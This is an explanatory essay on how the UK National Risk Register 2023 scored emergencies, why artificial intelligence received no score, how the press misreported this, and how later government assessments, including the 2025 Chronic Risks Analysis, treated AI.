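# How the UK National Risk Register 2023 assessed artificial intelligence as a risk

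## What is the National Risk Register, and how does it score a risk?

The National Risk Register is the UK government's public assessment of the most serious emergencies the country could face. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government, produces it. The first edition appeared in 2008 and the eighth on 3 August 2023, going by the list of editions in the Emergency Planning College's *UK Resilience Lessons Digest* (2023). The current edition dates from July 2026.

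The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* covers 89 risks under nine themes, which run from terrorism and cyber attacks through accidents, weather and disease to public disorder and war. Most entries describe a bad but believable version of the emergency, place it on a grid of likelihood against impact, and note what responders would need and how long recovery might take. Artificial intelligence is not among the 89 risks. The government discussed it separately and did not score it. How much that omission matters depends on how the register scores risks.

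The government wrote the 2023 edition for emergency planners, charities with a role in a crisis, businesses (especially those that run power, telecoms and other critical infrastructure) and academics who can challenge the assessments. It did not aim the edition at the general public, for whom it runs separate campaigns on terrorist attacks, severe weather and online security. Local planners read the register alongside a community risk register, which the emergency services and their partners in an area compile.

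These readers use the register to prepare for emergencies. Many different emergencies have the same few consequences, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, so the government builds general capabilities to deal with those consequences. For the register, it picks a representative range of risks instead of trying to list them all. A danger's absence from the register is therefore weak evidence that officials thought it was small.

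### The classified assessment behind the register

The National Risk Register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document that central government and local planners use. Until 2019 officials kept two assessments, one of domestic emergencies over five years and one of wider security risks over twenty years. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) merged them so that officials could compare a flood with a terrorist attack on one scale. The public inquiry into Covid-19 later released parts of that document.

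The 2023 register was the first to follow the NSRA's structure and content and to use the same method. Oliver Dowden (2023), then Deputy Prime Minister, wrote in the *Foreword* that the government had withheld information only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. Officials finalised the assessment in autumn 2022, using about 25,000 pieces of data, so the scores were most of a year old when the public first saw them.

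That assessment covered only acute risks, which the government defines as discrete events that may require an emergency response, such as a wildfire or a biological attack. A chronic risk poses a continuous challenge that erodes "our economy, community, way of life, and/or national security", generally over a longer period. The government tends to respond to chronic risks by changing strategy and policy, and its usual examples are climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The two categories overlap in practice because a chronic risk can make an acute one more likely or worse, which is called amplification. A warmer climate brings more of the weather that causes floods, and a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked on the secondary infections. The government now assesses 26 chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis*.

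### From scenario to score

Every risk has an owner, normally the department responsible for the subject, which can score the risk only once it has been accepted into the NSRA. A guide to the method, written for a cycle before 2022 and released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), lists the entry criteria at that time. The risk had to be a civil emergency in law or a serious threat to national security. It generally needed at least a one in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, or credible evidence that somebody had both the intent and the capability to carry out the attack. It also had to do considerable harm, and its consequences had to differ from those of scenarios already on the list. Officials placed risks that did not meet the criteria "under review", and one possible reason was that there was not enough evidence to assess the risk.

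For each risk included, the owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. This is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations, and is a basis for planning, not a forecast. Under the older guide, owners had to base it on intelligence, data or precedent. For example, the scenario for a cyber attack on health and social care is based on WannaCry, the global ransomware attack of 2017, which affected about 30% of NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services). The scenario is more severe than WannaCry, with ransomware infecting at least half of the computer systems in health and care and the rest disrupted as staff take them offline.

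The likelihood score covers only an event as severe as this scenario, and the impact score covers only the harm from that event, so frequent smaller attacks do not raise either score. Where versions of a risk would need quite different planning, the owner writes several scenarios, as with coastal, river and surface water flooding, which each have their own.

Likelihood is the percentage chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years for non-malicious risks, such as storms and accidents, or within two years for malicious ones, such as terrorism. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which keeps the same periods, explains that they differ because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The percentage falls into one of five bands, each covering chances roughly five times as high as the band below. Impact has its own scale from 1 to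 5, for which the government published sample thresholds.

| Score | Likelihood: chance within the period | Impact: label | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | catastrophic | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

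The top likelihood band starts as low as 25% because everything in the NSRA is a fairly unlikely event.

For storms and accidents, departments estimate the percentage from data, modelling and expert analysis. Attacks need a different method because an attacker chooses whether and when to act. Assessors weigh the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine these into a single percentage. They use the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment yardstick, a standard table that matches verbal phrases to ranges of probability. Even a likelihood score of 4 out of 5 corresponds only to "highly unlikely", and the three lowest scores all fall within "remote chance". The Cabinet Office warned in 2019 that confidence in assessments of malicious risks was typically lower than for non-malicious ones, and that the intelligence method tended to place malicious risks towards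 the more likely side of the grid.

The government describes the two kinds of likelihood score as comparable. They use the same percentage ranges, but a storm's score covers five years and an attack's covers two, which is easy to miss when both appear on the same grid. A score of 4 means a 5–25% chance over the whole period. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 1–6% a year for a storm and about 2.5–13% a year for an attack, so the yearly chances can differ by a factor of about two and a half.

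Impact has seven dimensions:

- human welfare, which includes deaths, injuries and evacuation
- public behaviour and outrage
- essential services, from healthcare and transport to energy and telecommunications
- the economy
- the environment
- security, including the police, armed forces and borders
- international relations and order

Each dimension is scored from 0 to 5 for the scope, scale and duration of the harm, with the emphasis on harm inside the UK even when the event happens abroad. A single overall score combines the seven dimension scores. The method chapter, also published online as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, gives no formula for combining them, so an outsider cannot work back from the overall score to a number of deaths. The thresholds in the table are only examples. The 2020 register warned against reading such indicators as criteria that a risk has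 to meet, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* reproduces that warning. A risk might reach an overall 3 mainly by disrupting services, with far fewer than 41 deaths.

Experts from government, industry, charities and academia then challenge the figures. For the 2022 assessment they worked in groups. Some groups covered a theme such as cyber attacks, others covered a type of impact, and one covered the effects on vulnerable people. Their tasks included pointing out uncertainty and helping to resolve inconsistent impact scores. Each score has a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions made, and outside events that might change the assessment. On the charts for individual risks, lines extending from the dot show the uncertainty.

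Few risks in the finished register combine high likelihood with high impact. Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* (2023) counts five risks that scored 5 for impact. A pandemic was the most likely of these, at 5–25%. A large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack and a failure of the national electricity transmission system were both at 1–5%, and two kinds of nuclear accident were below 0.2%. Eight risks had a likelihood above 25%, but none of these scored above 3 for impact.

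### A worked example: cyber attacks on infrastructure

Entry 11 on the grid, "cyber attacks on infrastructure", has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3. The likelihood of a malicious risk covers two years, so a 4 means a 5–25% chance that the scenario happens at least once in that time. On the sample scales, an impact of 3 corresponds to 41–200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. Together, the scores do not mean that the government saw a 5–25% chance of a cyber attack that kills a hundred or so people.

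Entry 11 is a group, so no single scenario in the register matches that description. The government grouped its most sensitive risks by theme to protect the details, and plotted each group at the average of its risks' scores. Entry 11 combines ten scenarios: attacks on gas, electricity, civil nuclear power, fuel supply, health and social care, transport, telecommunications, a financial market network, a retail bank, and government. The attack on government also counts towards the grouped entry for conventional attacks.

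The ten scenarios differ a great deal. In the transport scenario, services fail for several hours and take some days to recover. In the nuclear scenario, operators may have to shut down a power station in a controlled way, which temporarily cuts supply. In the electricity scenario, the whole transmission system fails in winter. Everyone in Great Britain without a back-up generator loses mains power at once, the failure spreads to water, sewage, fuel, gas and telecommunications, and people die. Full restoration could take up to seven days, and some critical services could be out for months.

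The UK Government published no separate score for that attack, but it gave an accidental failure of the same system (entry 26a) an impact score of 5. A blackout caused by an attack would probably do at least as much harm, particularly as the government notes that recovery from a cyber attack could take longer than expected. An entry labelled "moderate" therefore includes an event whose impact would probably be catastrophic.

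Averaging adds to the problem because both scales are logarithmic. Suppose two hypothetical attacks differ only in their death tolls, with 8 deaths in one (a score of 1) and 1,001 in the other (a score of 5). Their average score is 3, the band for 41–200 deaths, but their average death toll is about 500, which belongs in band 4. Averaging likelihoods causes a similar problem, because the average describes a typical attack in the group and doesn't show how likely it is that at least one will happen. If ten independent attacks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 65%, which is in the top band, but the grouped entry would still show a 4. Real attacks are not independent, so the true gap may be smaller. The Cabinet Office made a related point about animal disease in 2019, when it said that the chance of one particular outbreak may be low while the chance of any outbreak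 at all is much higher.

### What a risk needs before it can have a score

Entry 11 is a crude summary of the risks grouped under it, but the method can produce it because each of those risks can be scored on the scales. Each describes a defined event that people would recognise if it happened, such as a grid failing or a bank's systems going down. The event either happens or doesn't within a stated period, here two years, and the department can estimate the harm, however roughly, on at least some of the seven dimensions.

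The register includes risks that have no precedent in the UK. Great Britain has never had a nationwide loss of power, and the UK has not seen an attack on telecommunications as large as the one in the register's scenario. The assessments of these two risks rely on events abroad and judgements about what hostile states can do.

Slow-moving problems are harder to fit to the first requirement. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in 2019 that it was difficult to define a worst case for something that is not typically a discrete event. Under the guide that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released, owners of chronic risks were to write the scenario as an increase or decrease over a specified period. The 2019 assessment treated organised crime as a significant increase in activity, and the growth of antimicrobial resistance was on the same grid as pandemic influenza. But such a score measures the increase and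 reflects little of the harm that already occurs every day. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a separate but linked process for chronic risks, and the government left them out of the 2022 assessment, so a risk without a discrete event could no longer be placed on the grid.

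## What did the 2023 register say about AI, and why did it give no score?

The government wrote about AI in three places in the 2023 register: one sentence in the foreword, two sentences on page 17 and a box of seven sentences on page 19. These passages total about 260 words in a 191-page document. The summaries of individual risks in chapter 4, which fill most of those pages, don't mention AI.

### The three passages

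In the foreword, Dowden wrote that technologies such as AI were transforming the world, bringing opportunities and "a number of risks", which he did not name.

The register's most informative passage on AI is two sentences on page 17, in a paragraph about how chronic risks make acute ones worse. After citing climate change and antimicrobial resistance, the UK government described AI as "another risk being examined", with implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". Its examples were that AI could increase harmful misinformation and disinformation (false information spread by mistake or on purpose) and could reduce economic competitiveness "if handled improperly".

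This wording commits the government to very little. "Being examined" means only that work was in progress. "Spanning" could mean that AI is itself both kinds of risk, or that it is a chronic risk that aggravates acute ones. The second reading fits the paragraph better. The harm to competitiveness depends on somebody handling AI badly, but the government did not explain whether that meant adopting it too slowly, adopting it carelessly or something else. The harms listed are only examples, so the government may have had others in mind, but it did not mention cyber attacks, weapons or AI systems acting outside human control.

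The box on page 19 begins with opportunities, such as progress in pharmaceuticals, which a government team called the Foundation Models Taskforce was meant to speed up. The government then acknowledges "a range of potential risks" and uncertainty about AI's "transformative impact". The rest of the box is about policy. The government repeats a point from the Integrated Review Refresh, its 2023 update of security and foreign policy, that the UK's areas of strategic advantage also bring some vulnerability. It gives this as its reason for hosting the first global summit on AI safety, where countries, companies and researchers were to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the risks. It also cites the National AI Strategy of 2021 and a 2023 white paper, in which it had promised a central risk function to identify and monitor risks from AI.

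The government did not name a specific harm in the AI box. The three boxes before it include figures. Antimicrobial resistance causes an estimated 7,600 deaths a year in the UK, organised crime costs the country at least £37 billion a year, and the average UK temperature has risen by 1.2°C since the pre-industrial period. The AI box has no comparable figure, and most of its text describes what the government planned to do about the risk.

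### Why AI had no score

The entry on a cyber attack against a telecoms network is typical of a scored risk. In its scenario, millions of customers lose internet access and cannot make calls, even to 999. The disruption lasts up to 72 hours and could extend to weeks or months. The entry also names the lead department and explains what recovery would require.

The government gave no scenario, assessment period, likelihood score or impact score for AI, and it named no owner. Some published entries for acute risks also name no owner, but each of those risks has one under the method. The government did not present the taskforce or the planned central risk function as the owner of AI risk.

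The immediate reason AI had no score is that officials had left chronic risks out of the 2022 assessment. The government said emergency planners would find the documents easier to use if they covered only emergencies, and it had not yet finished setting up a separate process for chronic risks.

The method would also have been hard to apply to AI as the government described it. Misinformation already happens every day, so without a defined event its likelihood would be 100%, which would not help planners. The assessment period would also have been hard to choose, because a disinformation campaign is malicious and would be assessed over two years, while a loss of competitiveness is not malicious and would be assessed over five.

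The missing score means only that officials had not assessed AI by this method. It is poor evidence that they thought the risk was either low or grave. Antimicrobial resistance also had no score in 2023, yet its annual deaths in the UK are more than seven times the threshold for the top band on the sample scale. Organised crime was also unscored, yet its annual cost is in the top band for economic damage. Some acute risks are missing from the public grid as well. The register summarises an attack on a NATO ally and a conventional attack on the UK mainland, but neither has a published score, and the government keeps a scenario for a nuclear attack on the UK at a higher classification.

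### Was AI "officially classed" as a threat that would worsen cyber attacks?

Some press coverage made the government's position sound much firmer. An article that the news site OODA Loop excerpted opened by claiming that AI was now "officially classed as a security threat" to the UK. It added that the government considered AI a chronic risk, and that advanced AI could pose a significant threat if used to launch a cyber attack on the country.

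Describing AI as a chronic risk is fair. The government listed it among its examples of chronic risks, and Global Government Forum reported it as one of four. But "officially classed" suggests that the government had finished assessing AI, when it was still examining AI and building its process for assessing chronic risks. "Security threat" is also too strong. A chronic risk need not threaten national security, and the government did not describe either of its two examples of harm from AI as a security threat.

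Three years after the register, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 UK lawmakers backed a campaign for the government to recognise "superintelligence" as a threat to national and global security. Superintelligence is a narrower subject than AI in general, so the campaign does not disprove the 2023 headline, but it does suggest that its supporters did not think the register had settled the matter.

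The claim about cyber attacks has no basis in the register. Neither the passages on AI nor the summaries of the ten cyber scenarios link AI to cyber attacks. The closest wording is in the telecoms entry, where the government wrote that states and other groups were seeking an advantage through "advanced technological capabilities". That phrase could include AI, along with many other technologies.

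The claim probably began as a journalist's own comment. In the article that OODA Loop excerpted, the sentence about AI and cyber attacks is not a quotation, and the writer does not attribute it to the government. It comes shortly after a sentence about the government raising its impact score for cyber attacks and shortly before a quotation from page 19. Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* presents a very similar sentence as something the government had recognised in the register. The wording is so close that Digital Watch probably based its summary on the article or a copy of it.

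Other reports made the same confusion easy. Hackread's *AI Flagged as "Chronic Risk" in UK Government's Risk Register 2023 Report* put AI in its headline and then reported a 5–25% chance of a major cyber attack within two years. It did not claim that AI was responsible, but a reader who skimmed it might well think so. Muncaster (2023), in *Save Britannia*, said the government had warned that organisations would become more vulnerable as they relied more on AI, but the government had only made the general remark about strategic advantage and vulnerability. The article's link between AI and cyber attacks comes mainly from Arun Kumar, a regional director at the software vendor ManageEngine. The article also says a cyber attack on infrastructure could kill 201–1,000 people, but that range corresponds to an impact score of 4, and the register gave a score of 3.

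ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical* reported that the government now rated cyber attacks as more severe than a small chemical attack such as the Salisbury poisoning. The government did not attribute the rise in the cyber score to AI. It had also revised its impact measures since the previous edition, so the higher score does not necessarily mean that officials expected worse attacks.

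Tech Monitor (2023) discussed AI separately from the cyber scenarios. It quoted the phrase about chronic and acute risks and reported a complaint by the Labour MP Darren Jones that AI was "barely mentioned". Jones was right that the government had written little about it. He wanted the Prime Minister to set up a National Security Council sub-committee to deal with AI.

The prediction about cyber attacks was reasonable, and officials later made it themselves, but their warnings came two and three years after the register. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre said that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between a software flaw being disclosed and attackers exploiting it. IT Security Guru's *UK Government Sound Alarm Over AI Security Risk* (2026) reported an open letter in which ministers and the centre warned businesses that new AI models could do work that used to need rare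 expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software.

### How a chronic risk can change the score of an acute one

AI would amplify an existing risk if it made cyber attacks more likely or more damaging. The register contains better-developed examples of amplification, such as climate change, which appears in the entries for wildfires, storms, heatwaves, drought and all three kinds of flooding. According to the wildfire entry, longer and drier summers dry out vegetation, which leads to larger and more frequent fires. Sea-level rise similarly increases the risk of coastal flooding. Climate change has no score of its own, but the departments responsible for these risks can account for it when they estimate the chance of a fire or flood.

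Antimicrobial resistance mainly increases a risk's impact, since it would make a pandemic deadlier but no more likely. The government made this point on page 17 but did not mention resistance in the pandemic entry.

Even when a department accounts for amplification, the score may not change. In a hypothetical example with invented percentages, AI doubles the likelihood of each of two attacks.

| | Likelihood before | Likelihood after | Score before | Score after |
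|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 6% | 12% | 4 | 4 |
| Attack B | 4% | 8% | 3 | 4 |

Attack A's likelihood rises by six percentage points and its score stays the same, while attack B's rises by four and moves up a band. Each band covers a fivefold range, so doubling a likelihood changes the score only if it starts in the upper part of its band. In the 5% to 25% band, it would have to start above 12.5%. If risks were spread evenly along the logarithmic scale, doubling every likelihood would move only about 43% of them up a band (log 2 divided by log 5). A risk already in the top band, above 25%, could not move up.

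Impact scores have the same limitation. The register's pandemic scenario involves up to 840,000 deaths, but the top score of 5 starts just above 1,000. Antibiotic resistance could add many thousands of deaths to that scenario without changing its score.

The effects of AI could therefore be hidden in the cyber scores. Assessors could have raised their estimate of attackers' capability because of AI without the published score changing, though nothing in the register indicates that they did.

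The government named two harms, disinformation and a loss of competitiveness, but the 2023 grid had no entry for either, so there was no score to change. Interference in elections appears only as one possible result of an attack on government. Disinformation might also make public disorder more likely, and public disorder did have an entry, with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2. But the government did not make that connection, and its disorder scenario refers only to long-standing grievances and reactions to a single incident.

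### The assessment and ChatGPT

The scores are also older than most of the text about AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The government publishes its National AI Strategy |
| Autumn 2022 | Officials finalise the assessment behind the register |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | The government publishes the Integrated Review Refresh and its white paper on AI |
| 3 August 2023 | The government publishes the register |

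Robert Hall, who wrote a book on resilience, listed the spread of AI among the changes since the previous register in 2020. Much of the public attention to AI came after ChatGPT, which was released so late in autumn 2022 that the assessors can have taken little or no account of it. The box on page 19 was written after its release, since it mentions the white paper and the planned summit.

This timing does not explain why AI had no score, since climate change had no score either and scientists had studied it for decades. The timing matters more for the cyber scores. If their two-year period began when officials finalised the assessment, it ran until autumn 2024, and nearly all of it fell after the release of ChatGPT. The government updated some of the register's text after finalising the assessment. For example, it mentioned the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey and Syria in the entry on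 humanitarian crises overseas. But the government did not report reassessing the cyber risks in light of the new AI models.

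## How did earlier registers differ, and where was AI assessed instead?

The government left chronic risks out of the 2023 register, although the 2020 edition had scored some of them, such as antimicrobial resistance and organised crime, on the same grid as floods and terrorist attacks. AI was not on that grid, so the 2023 change did not remove an existing score for it. After the change, any assessment of AI would have to appear elsewhere, and the government took almost two years to publish one that covered chronic risks.

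### The 2017, 2020 and 2023 editions

| | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on the grid | 28, on two grids | 38 | 63 |
| Period for likelihood | five years | one year | two years for attacks, five for other risks |
| Impact scale | 1 to 5 | A to E | 1 to 5 |
| Chronic risks | antimicrobial resistance discussed but not scored | antimicrobial resistance and organised crime scored | none scored |
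| Disinformation | no summary | a summary but no score | no summary or score |
| Interference in democracy | no entry | scored at the lowest impact level | no entry of its own |

The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) put attacks on a separate grid, which ranked them from low to high "relative plausibility" without percentages, so readers could not compare the chance of a flood with the chance of a bombing. The 2020 edition put both kinds of risk on one grid.

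The usual comparison of 38 risks in 2020 with 89 in 2023 exaggerates the register's growth, because many of the 38 were groups of risks and the 89 are individual risks. Animal disease, for example, was one entry in 2020 and four in 2023. Hall's comparison of the 38 with the 63 numbered entries on the 2023 grid is fairer. Much of the remaining increase came from declassification, so it is not evidence that the country faced more dangers.

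The likelihood scores are also hard to compare. In 2020 the UK government estimated the chance of each scenario in the next year. In 2023 it kept the same percentage bands but applied them to longer periods, which makes the same danger look more likely. A flood with a 2% chance each year falls in the 1–5% band on the 2020 grid. Its chance over five years is nearly 10%, which puts it in the 5–25% band on the 2023 grid. The government described the two-year period used for attacks in 2023 as unchanged. That seems to refer to the test for including a risk, which in 2020 was whether it could plausibly happen within two years.

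The 2020 register added a summary of disinformation. The government described how foreign states, extremists and criminals use fake accounts to spread false stories, and gave examples such as the theory linking Covid-19 to 5G, after which people burned phone masts. It did not score disinformation, but it did score "undermining the democratic process" for the first time. Both entries had gone by 2023, presumably as part of the removal of chronic risks. Harmful misinformation and disinformation was still the government's first example in 2023 of what AI could make worse. The 2020 edition covered that harm in more detail but did not connect it with AI. Interference in democracy returned in the July 2026 edition, which has a section on it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

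### Was AI in the register before 2023?

Accounts differ on whether earlier registers included AI. In the 2023 register, the UK government presented its boxes on climate change, antimicrobial resistance, organised crime and AI as examples of chronic risks "previously found in the NRR", but Tech Monitor reported that AI was in the register for the first time.

AI appears once in the 2020 edition, on page 14, in a section on long-term trends. The UK government wrote that advances such as AI and quantum technologies would change how the economy functions and how people work. It said that much of this change might be beneficial and that everyone should "remain aware" of it. It did not call AI a risk or name a specific harm, and it said the register did not assess the likelihood or impact of these trends.

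Tech Monitor was therefore slightly wrong, and the government's phrase is only loosely true. Antimicrobial resistance and organised crime had scores and full summaries in 2020, but climate change and AI were only background trends.

AI had no entry on the 2017 or 2020 grids, but the phrase also led others to think that it had been removed from the register. Owen's (2023) Civil Service World article, *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, listed AI among the risks that the government had dropped. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* similarly included AI among the chronic risks that the new edition "separates out".

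### Did the rating for cyber attacks rise?

The impact rating for cyber attacks rose by one level, from B in 2020 to 3 in 2023. The two scales correspond closely, because levels B and C have the same sample thresholds for deaths and cost as scores of 2 and 3. In the 2023 labels, the rating went from "limited" to "moderate".

ITPro reported a rise from "minor" to "moderate". This sounds like a rise of two levels because "minor" is the 2023 label for a score of 1, but the 2020 levels had no names. ITPro probably took "minor" from the sample indicators for level B, which include a "minor impact" on public perception.

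Even without the impact measures introduced in 2023, the rise would be weak evidence that officials expected worse attacks. Both ratings are averages across a group of attacks, and the groups may differ, since the 2020 entry was for "cyber attacks" and the 2023 entry was for cyber attacks on infrastructure. Suppose a group contains eight attacks that each score 2. Adding two that score 5 raises the average to 2.6, which rounds to 3, although none of the original attacks has become more harmful.

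The likelihood ratings don't show a growing threat either. Both editions put cyber attacks in the 5–25% band, but the 2020 edition assessed the chance within one year and the 2023 edition assessed it within two.

### Why the government took chronic risks out

Two outside reviews influenced the 2023 method. Both began around the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, which had exposed flaws in the existing system. In the 2017 register, the government had estimated that a new infectious disease might cause up to 100 deaths.

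The House of Lords set up a committee on risk assessment and risk planning in October 2020. It heard 85 witnesses, read a restricted version of the classified assessment and took evidence on AI as one of its case studies. The committee's report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), concluded that the government's process did not account for chronic or long-term risks and was biased against unlikely but very harmful ones. The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with "the spirit" of the report. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), one committee member said he had joined in the hope of examining extreme risks from technologies such as AI, but that planning had rarely looked more than two years ahead.

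The Lords complained that chronic risks received too little attention. The argument for removing them came from the Royal Academy of Engineering, which the Cabinet Office commissioned in January 2021 to review the method. The Academy recommended a separate process for chronic risks. It found them hard to compare with acute risks, which some users of the assessment likened to "comparing apples and oranges", and chronic risks could also confuse local planners.

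The government's stated reason, ease of use for emergency planners, is a good one for having two documents, but it does not explain why the government removed chronic risks from the first before the second was ready. The Integrated Review Refresh set out the government's plan for a replacement process in March 2023, months after officials had finalised the classified assessment without chronic risks.

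### The objection, and how far it applies to AI

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks, argued in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* that removing chronic risks from the register made a "timely and thorough" assessment of them elsewhere more important. CLTR did not ask the government to put them back, but it wanted that assessment to look 15–25 years ahead and to include extreme risks.

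The lack of a public assessment mattered less for most of the risks in the 2023 boxes, because other publications covered them. The National Crime Agency publishes a yearly assessment of organised crime, and the government publishes a climate change risk assessment every five years. Antimicrobial resistance had a national action plan. For AI, the government cited a strategy and a white paper, which set out policy but do not assess how likely or harmful the risks are. The lack of a public assessment is therefore a stronger objection for AI than for the risks that had lost their scores.

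In a UK Government update on resilience in December 2023, the Deputy Prime Minister listed "early examples of artificial intelligence being misused" alongside Russian aggression, cyber attacks and extreme weather as events that had already shown the effect of such risks over the past year.

### The October 2023 paper on generative AI

The UK Government published its first substantial assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, two months after the register. Officials judged that generative AI, which creates new content such as text and images, was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, but that it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. They thought digital risks such as cyber attacks and fraud were the most likely and would do the most harm by 2025. They expected risks to politics and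 society to grow until they were equally significant, and thought physical risks would probably rise as companies built AI into infrastructure.

Officials were much more specific here than in the register. They described how AI could help attackers write tailored phishing messages and replicate malicious software. They also warned that it could gather knowledge useful for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, though an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

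They also gave probabilities, using a version of the yardstick that assessors apply to attacks in the register.

| Judgement about the period to 2025 | Phrase used | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI will keep making it easier for less skilled attackers to do what they previously could not | almost certain | 95–100% |
| Criminals will adopt it as fast as the general population | highly likely | 80–90% |
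| It will speed up some related technologies, such as quantum computing and biotechnology | realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| It will fully automate computer hacking | unlikely | 25–35% |
| Open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones | highly unlikely | 10–20% |

An attack as probable as fully automated hacking would get the register's top likelihood score, even though that probability is described as "unlikely".

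The paper still could not have supplied a score for the register, because its probabilities are mostly about what AI will be able to do and who will use it. None is the chance of a defined event that kills a given number of people or costs a given sum. Officials ranked the harms without measuring them. They also stopped at 2025 because the technology was moving so fast, so the paper lacks the long view that CLTR wanted.

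Officials were willing to give probabilities for AI over a period close to the two years that the register uses for attacks. This weakens one possible defence of the register, that AI was too uncertain for probabilities.

### The technology department's AI risk register

CLTR had welcomed the central risk function that the government promised in its white paper. The technology department now keeps an AI risk register, separate from the National Risk Register. Officials can use it to decide which risks need regulation or research. It meets the objection about public assessment only to the extent that people outside government can read it, because a hospital or a council cannot plan around an assessment it has not seen.

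### The Chronic Risks Analysis of 2025

The UK Government published the full replacement for the register's missing chronic risks, the Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA), on 8 July 2025, 23 months after the register. It described the CRA as its first dedicated assessment of medium- to long-term risks. The CRA lists 26 risks, including AI, disinformation, climate change and antimicrobial resistance. One, the use of end-to-end encryption, has no published assessment because the government was still reviewing it.

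For the CRA, officials reviewed the literature on each chronic risk, held workshops on how it might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were likely to affect each other. The CRA has no equivalent of the register's grid. The UK Government argued that "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments" are less effective for chronic risks because these risks are so systemic and enduring.

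The four-page chapter on AI focuses on frontier AI, highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It covers many more harms than the 2023 register did. Some come from flaws in the systems, such as unfair decisions based on biased data, or from attackers who corrupt training data. Others come from deliberate misuse, including fraud, convincing disinformation, cyber attacks and producing child sexual abuse material. The government expected AI to disrupt jobs, particularly repetitive work in fields such as finance and insurance, and noted that lower employment would reduce income tax revenue. It also raised concerns about privacy, copyright, energy use, global inequality and the market power of a few large companies.

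The chapter does not mention the possibility of AI systems acting outside human control, or a loss of economic competitiveness, which was one of the two harms named in 2023.

The government thought that, in the short term, AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media, especially among people who had lost work. It also thought easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could help less sophisticated attackers. For the longer term, it was unsure how many jobs AI would displace and whether countries would enter an arms race that made agreement on misuse harder to reach.

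A diagram at the end of the chapter links AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the dominance of large technology companies, and harm to vulnerable people. The other two are acute risks from the National Risk Register:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks:** frontier AI may help people design biological weapons.
- **Cyber attacks:** people could use AI to organise increasingly sophisticated attacks.

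The government had not made either link in the 2023 register. Both links give the departments that own these risks a reason to consider AI when estimating an attacker's capability. But the government did not estimate how much more likely or harmful AI makes either attack, so departments have no guide to how far they should change their figures.

The chapter gives no likelihood or impact score for AI itself, so a reader cannot tell from the CRA whether the government considers AI a greater risk than, for example, plant pests. Its most prominent figure is the growth in computing power used to train AI models, which doubles every three to four months, or increases 8- to 16-fold a year. That figure comes from a review published in 2023 and measures the resources used to develop AI, not the harm AI causes.

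The CRA also leaves much of the scenario-writing to its readers. The government advises organisations to combine several chronic risks, write their own short scenarios and imagine the consequences up to 20 years ahead, or further. In its worked example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, attacks increase, and firms cannot defend themselves because they cannot recruit enough skilled staff. This exercise covers roughly the period CLTR had asked for, but the AI chapter gives no dates for "short-term" or "longer-term" and contains no extreme scenario.

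The government called the CRA a snapshot and planned to publish a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029. By then the AI chapter could be four years old, and the 2023 paper on generative AI covered only a little more than the next two years. The government updated its register of acute risks sooner, in July 2026. In the guide to that register, it wrote that it continues to monitor how AI affects the listed risks, and that AI can already automate the launching of cyber attacks.

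## Should AI have been given an emergency scenario?

In 2023 the government wrote that AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks, but it did not mention AI in any of its summaries of acute risks. CLTR put this gap first in its list of ten areas for improvement. It gave accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation as examples of emergencies that AI could make worse.

A scenario for AI would have had practical effects. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) makes the department that owns a risk responsible for ensuring that response and recovery plans are in place. A hospital or council could also have checked its own plans against the scenario.

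Tech Monitor (2023) quoted only one critic of the AI passages, Darren Jones, who complained that ministers "don't know what to do" about AI and wanted the G7 to work with technology companies to speed up investment in AI safety. Jones was commenting on policy, so CLTR's objection, which is about emergency planning, is more relevant here.

### The case for leaving AI out

The best defence of the government is that AI is a possible cause of many emergencies rather than an emergency itself. A scenario needs a defined event, and "AI makes cyber attacks worse" does not describe one. A national power cut is a defined event, and hospitals need their generators during one whether or not an attacker used AI to cause it.

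Under the older guide to the method, a new scenario also had to have different consequences from those already on the list. A power cut caused with the help of AI would fail that test. The UK Government reasoned similarly in its 2026 guide, describing national stockpiles and expert response teams as preparation for common consequences, whatever their cause.
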